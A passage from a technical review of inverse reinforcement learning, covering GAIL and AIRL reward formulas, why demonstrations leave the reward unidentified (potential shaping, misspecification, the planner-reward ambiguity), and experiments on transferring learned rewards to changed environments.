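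The explanation fits, but they did not test it separately, and the evidence for the reversal comes from two tasks. Some of the hammer recordings had low returns and may have been failures. Smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation also worked better with human data. So did a discriminator that ignored the actions, unlike with most of the other data. These differences are a good reason to distrust methods tuned only on demonstrations from trained policies.

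Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay close behind. The results for dropout and weight decay were surprising because Orsini and colleagues had not seen anyone use them for adversarial imitation. Dropout worked best at high rates of 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units.

On the four easiest tasks, the agents did very well with no regulariser, which contradicts an earlier study that had found a gradient penalty necessary. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at least 100 times lower than the policy's, and learning that slowly seems to act as a form of regularisation.

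Some routine choices mattered more than the reward formula. Rescaling the observations to a common range could help or hurt a great deal, depending on the task. Off-policy algorithms needed far less interaction with the environment than PPO, a successor to the TRPO algorithm that GAIL used. Ho and Ermon's suggestion of starting from a cloned policy helped little, because updates based on an untrained discriminator quickly ruined the policy.

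### Later tests and a formula found by search

In 2025, Chirra and colleagues compared the same four rewards and found much the same pattern. On simulated robots with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, the AIRL reward was slightly better than GAIL's. On small arcade games, where episodes can end early, the AIRL reward and $\log D$ did poorly, probably because their mostly negative values encouraged the agent to lose quickly. The FAIRL reward did poorly on both.

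They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose new formulas by combining and altering the old ones. Each candidate's score was how closely the policy trained with it matched the expert on the game Space Invaders. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1],$$

where $x$ is the logit and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and rises in an S-shape. At $x=0$ it is 0.25, and at $x=-2$, where Chirra and colleagues found mostly random behaviour, it is 0.002. The GAIL reward at $x=-2$ is 0.127, still 18% of its value at $x=0$, so it pays noticeably for bad play.

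On Space Invaders, the new formula scored 12.5% higher than GAIL. It also did better than the four older rewards on the other arcade games and on most measures for the simulated robots. It doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so no theory guarantees that it leads to imitation. It is always positive, so it keeps the survival bonus, which helps in games where staying alive earns points. On a task that ends when the agent succeeds, it would presumably need the absorbing-state correction as much as GAIL does.

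Their results give less support to the 2021 advice on regularisers. On the arcade games, using the settings from Orsini and colleagues, GAIL scored 0.85 of the expert's level with no regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. The new formula did best with weight decay, at 0.96. The best regulariser seems to depend on the task and the reward formula, and a setting tuned for robot control may not work for games. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, so these experiments don't test whether the GAIL reward is still the better choice for human data.

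## Why demonstrations do not determine the reward

Behaviour that fits one reward also fits many others, which is a problem for every method that infers rewards. In the mildest case, the rewards differ only by a constant. If episodes never end, adding a constant $c$ at each step raises the return of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it does not change which policies are best. If episodes can end early, the constant can change what a learner does. Some of the other rewards that fit are harmless variants, but some fit the demonstrations perfectly and produce the opposite behaviour once the environment changes.

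### Constants, units and indifference

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the ambiguities that a better experiment can remove from those that no experiment can. They prove that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves an optimal agent's behaviour the same in every environment. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which represent the same preferences.

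If we assume only that the expert acts optimally, no experiment can rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Amin and Singh therefore don't require an algorithm to recognise an indifferent expert, since an algorithm that always did so would mistake some experts who have preferences for indifferent ones.

Demonstrations reveal more about the reward when the expert maximises reward plus causal entropy, with a known weight $\lambda$ on the entropy. With a constant reward, this expert would act as randomly as possible, so more predictable behaviour shows that it prefers some actions to others. If it has such preferences, doubling its reward would make its choices more consistent, so the randomness in the demonstrations reveals the reward's scale. Adding a constant to the reward still doesn't change the expert's behaviour.

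### Potential shaping

A less obvious change to the reward also leaves behaviour alone. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and define

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory the extra reward is

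$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first appears twice, with opposite signs. The policy has no influence on the starting state $s_0$. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best one stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. It also holds with an entropy bonus, since shaping doesn't affect the entropy. Adding a constant is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

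The Bellman flow constraints lead to the same result. Every occupancy measure satisfies one such equation per state, so any reward that is a weighted sum of the equations' coefficients, with the potentials as weights, gives all policies the same return.

### Swapping the actions

Suppose the true reward in the two-state world is 1 for any action in B and 0 for any action in A, with $\gamma=0.9$. Shaping it with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$ changes the reward for switching in A to $0+0.9\times10-0=9$ and the reward for staying in B to $1+0.9\times10-10=0$.

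| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 |
| B, switch | 1 | −9 |

The two columns are very different, but the best policy under both is to switch in A and stay in B. Under either column, starting from A, that policy earns 9 and the learner that leaves A only half the time earns 8.182.

Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "switch" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it. Under the true reward, the agent still goes to B and remains there, using the opposite actions. Under the shaped reward, "switch" in A still gives a reward of 9, but it now leaves the agent in A, where it can repeat the action. The agent therefore remains in A forever, with a shaped return of 90 and a true return of 0. If it starts in B, it moves to A immediately.

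The shaped table fails because its 9 was the reward for arriving in B, recorded under an action that no longer leads there. Attaching rewards to whole transitions $(s,a,s')$ does not guarantee a fix. A learner that found a reward of 9 for moving from A to B by any action would still go to B after the swap. But in the original world "switch" never leaves the agent in A, so the demonstrations do not limit the reward for that transition. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). When rewards may depend on the next state, a learned reward can fit the original environment perfectly and still have any expected value in the new one at each state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed.

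### What one expert leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit an expert whose policy is fully known. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times causal entropy, and that the observer knows $\lambda$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Such an expert chooses actions with probability $\pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$, so $Q=V+\lambda\log\pi$. Since $Q$ is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

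$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy determines the first term but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be any function of the state, and the resulting reward will have that function as its value function and the expert's policy as its optimal policy. Every reward that fits has this form, and these rewards differ only by potential shaping.

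Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the observer must find $nk$ rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ degrees of freedom in the reward. In the two-state world, the observer must work out four rewards from two numbers.

Setting $V=0$ gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi$. This reward fits perfectly, but it is just the policy written as a reward, so there is no reason to expect it to transfer better than the policy. Rawat and Rust use the same example to show that a perfect fit is no evidence that a reward is the true one.

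Demonstrations from an expert that never makes mistakes constrain the reward even less. They show which action is best but not by how much, so the penalty for every other action could be tiny or enormous. If the expert is noisy, how often it makes each mistake reveals the difference in value. With $\lambda=1$, an expert that picks the worse of two actions 1% of the time must value it $\log 99=4.6$ lower than the better one. The observer still can't tell how much of that 4.6 is immediate reward and how much is the value of the states that follow.

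A perfect expert also avoids some states. If episodes in the two-state world start in B, the expert stays there and never shows what it would do in A. The rewards in A could then be any numbers below 1, since the expert would have gone there if they were higher. Even rewards of minus one million would fit the demonstrations as well as the true rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity mostly disappears for noisy experts, which eventually try every action. Only the rewards for transitions that no behaviour could reach then remain unconstrained.

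### Watching experts in several environments

Swapping the actions makes the shaped reward fail, and it also provides a way to detect that reward. An observer who saw the expert in both worlds would see it go to B both times, and could rule out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove a version of this for entropy-regularised experts. Observing two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, or face different transition probabilities, determines the reward up to a constant if these differ enough.

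The formula above explains why. Each expert gives an expression for the reward in terms of its own unknown values, $V_1$ or $V_2$. Setting the two expressions equal produces one linear equation per state-action pair, with $2n$ unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into a condition that a computer can check. The matrix of these equations must have rank $2n-1$, which means that the equations fix everything except one overall constant:

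$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

Here $P^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in expert $i$'s environment. For the two-state world and its swapped version, the rank is 3, as required, so two noisy experts would be enough to determine the reward. The rank is also 3 for two experts in the original world with different discount factors. An impatient expert puts less weight on future states, so comparing it with a patient one separates immediate reward from later reward. As the two discount factors get closer, the comparison becomes less informative, and small errors in the estimated policies have a larger effect on the inferred reward.

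Rolland and colleagues tested the rank condition on a grid of 100 squares where randomness sometimes changed the agent's moves. They could recover the reward up to a constant from experts facing two different levels of randomness, or from experts with two different discount factors. The experts were computed policies in known environments, so the experiment confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about recordings of people. When transition probabilities are estimated, the check becomes less reliable because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix.

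Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can fully identify the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, like the weather. A bonus for every rainy day, for example, affects no decision, so behaviour can't reveal it. Failing to identify such a bonus does little damage, because it can't make decisions worse. They also give a rank condition for the weaker goal of transferring the reward to a new environment. The condition holds when watching another expert in that environment would not narrow the possible rewards any further. In a grid with wind, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns, although the reward remained unidentified.

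Amin and Singh consider an observer who can choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts, like a psychologist who rebuilds a maze for the same mouse. If the reward depends only on the state and the observer can impose any transition probabilities, the observer can determine the reward up to its units with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Few real experimenters have that much control. For an observer limited to a fixed list of environments, they show that repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

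### When the ambiguity matters

Many users want a good policy, not the reward itself. If someone trains a robot to copy a demonstration in the same workshop, any of the rewards that fit the expert will provide one. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help the learner imitate. Reward shaping does not cause GAIL to fail in a fixed environment, though GAIL can fail there for other reasons, such as a discriminator that relies on accidental features of the recordings.

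Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether a data source is good enough for a particular use of the reward. The source is good enough if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result in that use. By this test, demonstrations from a noisy expert are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but not to find one after the transition probabilities change.

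We can apply the same test to other kinds of data. Suppose a person judges which of two short clips of behaviour is better, and errs more often when the clips are close in value. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited judgements like these, with an exact model of the errors, leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. The judgements can reveal shaping because a clip can be a single step long. Under the true reward, one step of staying in B is worth 1 more than one step of switching in A, but in the shaped table it is worth 9 less. Comparisons of whole trajectories from the same starting state can't distinguish the two rewards, because shaping changes both trajectories' totals by the same amount.

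This ambiguity is also harmless under some changes to the environment. If $r'$ is a shaped version of $r$, and we add the same known amount $g(s,a)$ to both, the results still differ only by shaping. A road toll whose size is known in units of reward is such an addition, so every reward that fits an entropy-regularised driver's present routes predicts the same response to the toll. But rebuilding a junction so that the same turn leads to a different road changes the transition probabilities, and the predictions can then disagree.

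### How economists fill the gap

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models, their counterpart to IRL, care mainly about predicting how people would behave under changed conditions. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and Rawat and Rust note that the rate varied too little to estimate the effect of a cut from past data. Researchers instead estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and calculated how they would behave under other rates.

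These models have the same $n$ missing numbers as IRL. A common remedy is to assume the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies exactly $n$ numbers and makes the solution unique. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless, as the two-state world illustrates. If an economist assumes that staying put has zero reward in both states, the only reward table that fits a noisy expert with the true reward is the shaped one, with 9 for switching in A and −9 for switching in B. The economist would conclude that people enjoy moving to B and dislike leaving it, when in fact they like being there. The model would fit the data perfectly but fail if the actions were swapped.

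Anchoring can work when its assumptions are sound. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model estimated only on the control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the treatment changed the conditions people were choosing under. It supports those particular models but does not validate anchoring in general.

### Wrong models of the expert

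The theorems so far assume that the observer knows how the expert turns its reward into actions. Most IRL algorithms use one of three models of the expert: it is optimal, it maximises reward plus causal entropy, or it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses better actions exponentially more often but values each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. People fit none of these models exactly. For example, they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and they often avoid risk.

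If the observer assumes the wrong $\lambda$ for an entropy-regularised expert, the formula above shows that every reward that fits is multiplied by the same number, which only changes the units. A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of 1 per step, staying in B gives 1.5 and switching gives 0. A person with $\gamma=0.5$ stays in A, because that is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$, while moving to B is worth $0.5\times3=1.5$. An observer who knows the other rewards but assumes $\gamma=0.9$ would expect the person to move if the reward for staying in B were above 1.11, and so concludes that it is lower. A robot that used this conclusion to plan for the person with $\gamma=0.9$ would keep them in A for a return of 10, although moving to B would return 13.5.

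Such errors are usually called *misspecification*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the three models to tolerate an error. No model of human behaviour will ever be exact, so the aim is to find out how accurate one has to be. Skalse and Abate also review the experimental evidence, which is mixed. Wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but one study that built findings from psychology into its models found that the errors shrank as the models improved. Mistakes about which options the person had can be catastrophic.

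Most methods also assume that the expert knows the true transition probabilities, so a person who acts on a false belief appears to want the bad result that follows. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that avoided this problem by assuming a known reward. Servers presumably want to win the game, so the researchers could infer the players' beliefs about their chances from their choice of serves.

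### Aims and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who assumes nothing about the expert's rationality. They describe the expert by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and represents all the expert's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R)$ is the observed policy. Every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can return the observed policy for every reward.

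Three pairs are especially simple:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

If a planner and reward $(p,R)$ fit the demonstrations, so does the pair with both reversed. Someone who wants to be in B and plans well behaves exactly like someone who hates B and plans as badly as possible. Swapping the actions doesn't distinguish them, because both would go to B again. Observing more environments can remove the ambiguity due to shaping, but it can't tell these two people apart.

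Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward generates the observed policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy needs only a few extra instructions to produce any of the three pairs in the list, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the true planner and reward takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

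The mirror-image argument is hard to dispute in any ordinary programming language, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three simple ones, since it has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate. This is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a reasonable account of a person, which they say nobody has formalised.

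People infer each other's wants and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. The fairly weak assumption that people are better at getting what they want than at avoiding it excludes the mirror image, but not the second pair in the list, in which the person is perfectly rational and likes doing whatever they do. Excluding that pair requires an assumption about the reward, such as that it depends only on the state. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

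## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward that transfers

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but aims to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes. GAIL can't provide such a reward because its discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere at convergence. AIRL changes the discriminator's form so that it still yields a reward at that point. The method assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

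### Putting the policy into the discriminator

GAIL's discriminator has to learn what the learner does as well as what the expert does, since its best output depends on both. But a policy network already computes the probability of every action it takes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed putting this probability straight into the discriminator, which then only has to model the expert:

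$$D(\tau)=\frac{\tfrac1Z e^{r_\theta(\tau)}}{\tfrac1Z e^{r_\theta(\tau)}+q(\tau)}.$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the learner produces the trajectory $\tau$, $r_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total learned reward, and $Z$ is a constant that the discriminator also learns. The numerator is Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model of the expert. In code, the change is to subtract $\log q(\tau)$ from the network's output before the final sigmoid.

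This discriminator is optimal when the numerator equals the expert's probability of producing $\tau$, whatever the learner does. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is still 1/2 everywhere, but the numerator retains the reward.

Finn and colleagues show that training this GAN amounts to guided cost learning, the sample-based form of maximum entropy IRL. The $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is guided cost learning's estimate of the normalising constant. With that $Z$, the loss has the same gradient as the IRL objective, and the policy's objective is reward plus entropy. Ni and colleagues object that the derivation's importance weights, which are computed from the current reward model, are correct only at the optimum, so the gradient may be biased before then.

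Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the method and found that it failed on every benchmark except the simplest, a pendulum. A discriminator that judges whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy little guidance. Their own algorithm, AIRL, judges one step at a time:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}.$$

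### Why the advantage is a poor reward

AIRL rewards the learner with the discriminator's logit, which is now

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

The $-\log\pi$ terms add up to the policy's entropy, so the policy step is reinforcement learning on $f$ with an entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert, $D=1/2$ and therefore $e^f=\pi_E$. For an expert that maximises reward plus causal entropy, this gives

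$$f^*(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The difference $Q-V$ is the expert's advantage function, the value of an action compared with the value of the state.

Suppose that in the two-state world the true reward is 1 per step in B and 0 in A, with $\gamma=0.9$. An expert with an entropy weight of 1 then has $V(A)=12.41$ and $V(B)=13.41$, and heads for B 71% of the time from either state:

| State and action | Next state | Expert's probability | $f^*$ |
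|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0.289 | −1.241 |
| A, switch | B | 0.711 | −0.341 |
| B, stay | B | 0.711 | −0.341 |
| B, switch | A | 0.289 | −1.241 |

Used as a reward, $f^*$ reproduces the expert perfectly in the original environment. But it is the $\log\pi$ reward of the previous section, for which $V=0$ whatever the transition probabilities, so an entropy-regularised learner trained on it copies the expert's action probabilities in every environment. If the two actions swap effects, the learner still chooses "switch" in A 71% of the time, which now keeps it in A. It therefore heads for A as often as the expert headed for B. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics.

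### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL therefore builds $f$ from two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The last two terms are potential shaping with $h$ as the potential. They can account for the part of the advantage that comes from later rewards, which leaves the immediate reward in $g$. New policies are then trained on $g$ alone.

In the example, $f^*$ is 0.9 higher for going from A to B than for staying in A. Both transitions start in A, so the difference must come from $\gamma h(s')$, and $h(B)-h(A)=1$. The two transitions that end in B have equal values of $f^*$, so $g(B)-g(A)$ must equal $h(B)-h(A)$, which is 1. This is the true difference in reward, and an agent trained on $g$ after the swap goes to B.

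Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ recovers the expert's value function, each up to a constant. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state, that transitions are deterministic, and that the environment is decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states.

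An agent that must move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard at every step violates this condition, because every move changes the colour of its square. It is on white at every second step whatever its policy, so its behaviour can't show whether the reward includes a bonus for white squares. If the agent could wait in a later environment, a spurious bonus might make it stay on a white square forever. Allowing it to wait during training would link all the squares and remove the ambiguity.

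A further theorem shows that if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment is decomposable, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy there also gives the optimal policy under all other dynamics. Another shows the converse, that only a state-only reward can give the optimal policy under all dynamics.

Assuming a state-only reward excludes many tasks, such as those in which effort or fuel matters. If switching were penalized in the two-state world, the expert would be less likely to move from A to B than to stay in B. A state-only reward predicts the same probability of going to B from either state, so no choice of $g$ and $h$ would fit the expert exactly.

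### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only state 0 gave a reward. With a state-only $g$, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on that reward was still optimal after they drew new transition probabilities. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage instead, and a policy trained on it did only slightly better than random in the new environment.

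In a maze task, a point agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a reward that depended solely on the state reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow its old path, which the wall now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged ant. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations of a normal ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. State-only AIRL scored 130.3, averaged over five runs. A policy that GAIL had trained on the normal ant scored −58.8, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The AIRL ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that was not in the demonstrations.

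This is good evidence that the reward contained something the policy did not, although retraining on it achieved only 41% of the score available from the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because the GAIL policy had no practice with the disabled legs. A fairer comparison is with the whole-trajectory method, which also retrained on a state-only reward and scored −43.4. In these continuous tasks $g$ was a linear function, so the results don't show that a large neural network would recover a reward equally well.

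On ordinary imitation tasks, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment, the average scores were:

| Task | GAIL | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state-only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

Unrestricted AIRL did about as well as GAIL. Making the reward depend only on the state lowered the score slightly on Swimmer, by 12% on Ant and by more than half on Half-Cheetah. One possible reason for the Half-Cheetah drop is that the task's usual reward penalises large actions, which a state-only reward can't represent.

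### Training again from scratch

A reward is reusable only if a new policy can learn from it. Fu and colleagues warn that rewards learned alongside a policy tend to fit that policy's latest behaviour and lose the signal they gave to earlier policies. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

f-IRL, the method of Ni and colleagues, avoids using the discriminator as the reward. It alternates between training a policy on a state-only reward $r_\theta$ and changing the reward to reduce an f-divergence between the expert's state distribution $\rho_E(s)$ and the learner's, $\rho_\theta(s)$. Let $u(s)=\rho_E(s)/\rho_\theta(s)$ be the ratio of the two. For trajectories of length $T$ and an entropy weight $\alpha$, the gradient is

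$$\nabla_\theta D_f=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\operatorname{cov}_\tau\Bigl(\sum_t h_f(u(s_t)),\;\nabla_\theta r_\theta(\tau)\Bigr),$$

where $r_\theta(\tau)$ is again the trajectory's total reward and $h_f(u)=f(u)-uf'(u)$, with $f$ now the divergence's generator. Because $h_f$ falls as the ratio rises, a gradient descent step raises the reward of trajectories through states that the learner visits too rarely. A discriminator may estimate the ratio, but the reward is a separate network and doesn't become constant when the ratio reaches 1.

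Policies trained from scratch on rewards that f-IRL learned from one demonstration earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. Maximum entropy IRL with a state-only neural reward did about as well. Training on AIRL's reward earned −3% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, and AIRL had imitated the expert so badly on the other three robots that Ni and colleagues did not test its rewards there.

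On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum entropy IRL 145.5. This suggests that transfer comes from the state-only reward and doesn't require AIRL's special discriminator. The small lead over AIRL's 130.3 means little, because the AIRL and true-reward scores in this comparison are identical to those in Fu and colleagues' paper and appear to come from it. The GAIL score, −29.9, is also the one they reported for the maze.

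The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm may explain some of AIRL's failures. Ni and colleagues had replaced the original TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that adds an entropy bonus. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that SAC improves AIRL's imitation but produces rewards that transfer poorly. They ran five transfer tests with mazes and ants, including an ant with legs twice the normal length. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and came close to training on the true reward.

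They blame the entropy bonus, which in their derivation adds a term to the reward that depends on the policy in the training environment. But that derivation assumes that the expert maximises only reward, while the learner also maximises entropy. Fu and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.1 for the ant and 1 for the maze, and their rewards transferred. The experiments are a good reason to avoid SAC when learning the reward, but the cause remains unclear.

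### When outcomes are random

Fu and colleagues state their first transfer theorem for any decomposable environment, but their proof works only if transitions are deterministic. Two state-only rewards that explain the same expert differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$. Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action. If each action leads to a single state, all the states reachable from $s$ in one step must have equal potentials, and decomposability extends this equality to the whole environment. If transitions are random, only the expected potentials must be equal, so the potentials of individual states can still differ.

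*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that shows how much this matters. In a world with states 0 and 1, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Each state can lead to both states, so the world is decomposable. But because the agent can't influence the next state, an expert who wants to be in state 1 behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it. A state-only reward with the wrong sign therefore fits the expert's behavior perfectly, but fails in a world where the agent can choose its next state.

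For random transitions, the condition must be that only a constant potential has the same expected next value for every action in each state. The 16-state experiments almost certainly satisfied it. Comparing the other three actions with the first in each state gives 48 equations for the potential's 16 values, and randomly drawn probabilities are very unlikely to allow any non-constant solution.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes the condition that $P-I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use random matrix theory to show that large random environments almost always satisfy this condition. They conclude that poor transfer must be due to the reinforcement learning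 algorithm.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because $P$ averages over the expert's actions, which hides whether the actions have different effects. The two-state world with the powerless agent satisfies the rank condition, since $P-I$ has rank 1, yet demonstrations there provide no information about the reward.

### How different the training environments must be

When the reward may depend on the action, demonstrations from several environments can replace the state-only assumption. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for whether two fully known experts determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing the test is not enough when the data are finite. They add to their example a second environment in which one action slightly affects the next state. The pair passes the test however slight the effect, but both experts remain almost optimal under the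 reward with the wrong sign.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, the shaping changes that leave behaviour alone form a flat subspace of the space of rewards. Two such subspaces always share the constant rewards, and the second principal angle $\theta_2$ between them measures how close they come to sharing anything else. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the policy it produces in any environment falls short of the true optimum by at most

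$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem and the type of regularisation. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes this bound 66 times larger. The other constants can also be enormous, so the formula is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting an actual error.

With one expert, they guarantee approximate transfer only to environments similar to the original. They tested learning from two experts on a grid where the wind blew north for one and east for the other. When stronger wind made the two environments more different, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

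Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one where a demonstration should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any training environment, so more demonstrations from the same environments can't reduce it.

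They compared methods on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, using 100 demonstrations and 10 possible training environments. In one type of training set, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In the other, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst shortfall in return, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Equally different environments | Unevenly different environments |
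|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, and learning a reward had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. GAIL did worst, which fits the theory, since the test trained new policies on GAIL's final reward. The rewards in this experiment could depend on the action, so it did not test state-only AIRL.

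In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, active selection without the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Active selection often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. Villin and colleagues have tested the method only on small problems where they could compute policies exactly, and leave neural network rewards to future work.

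## Methods without an alternating discriminator

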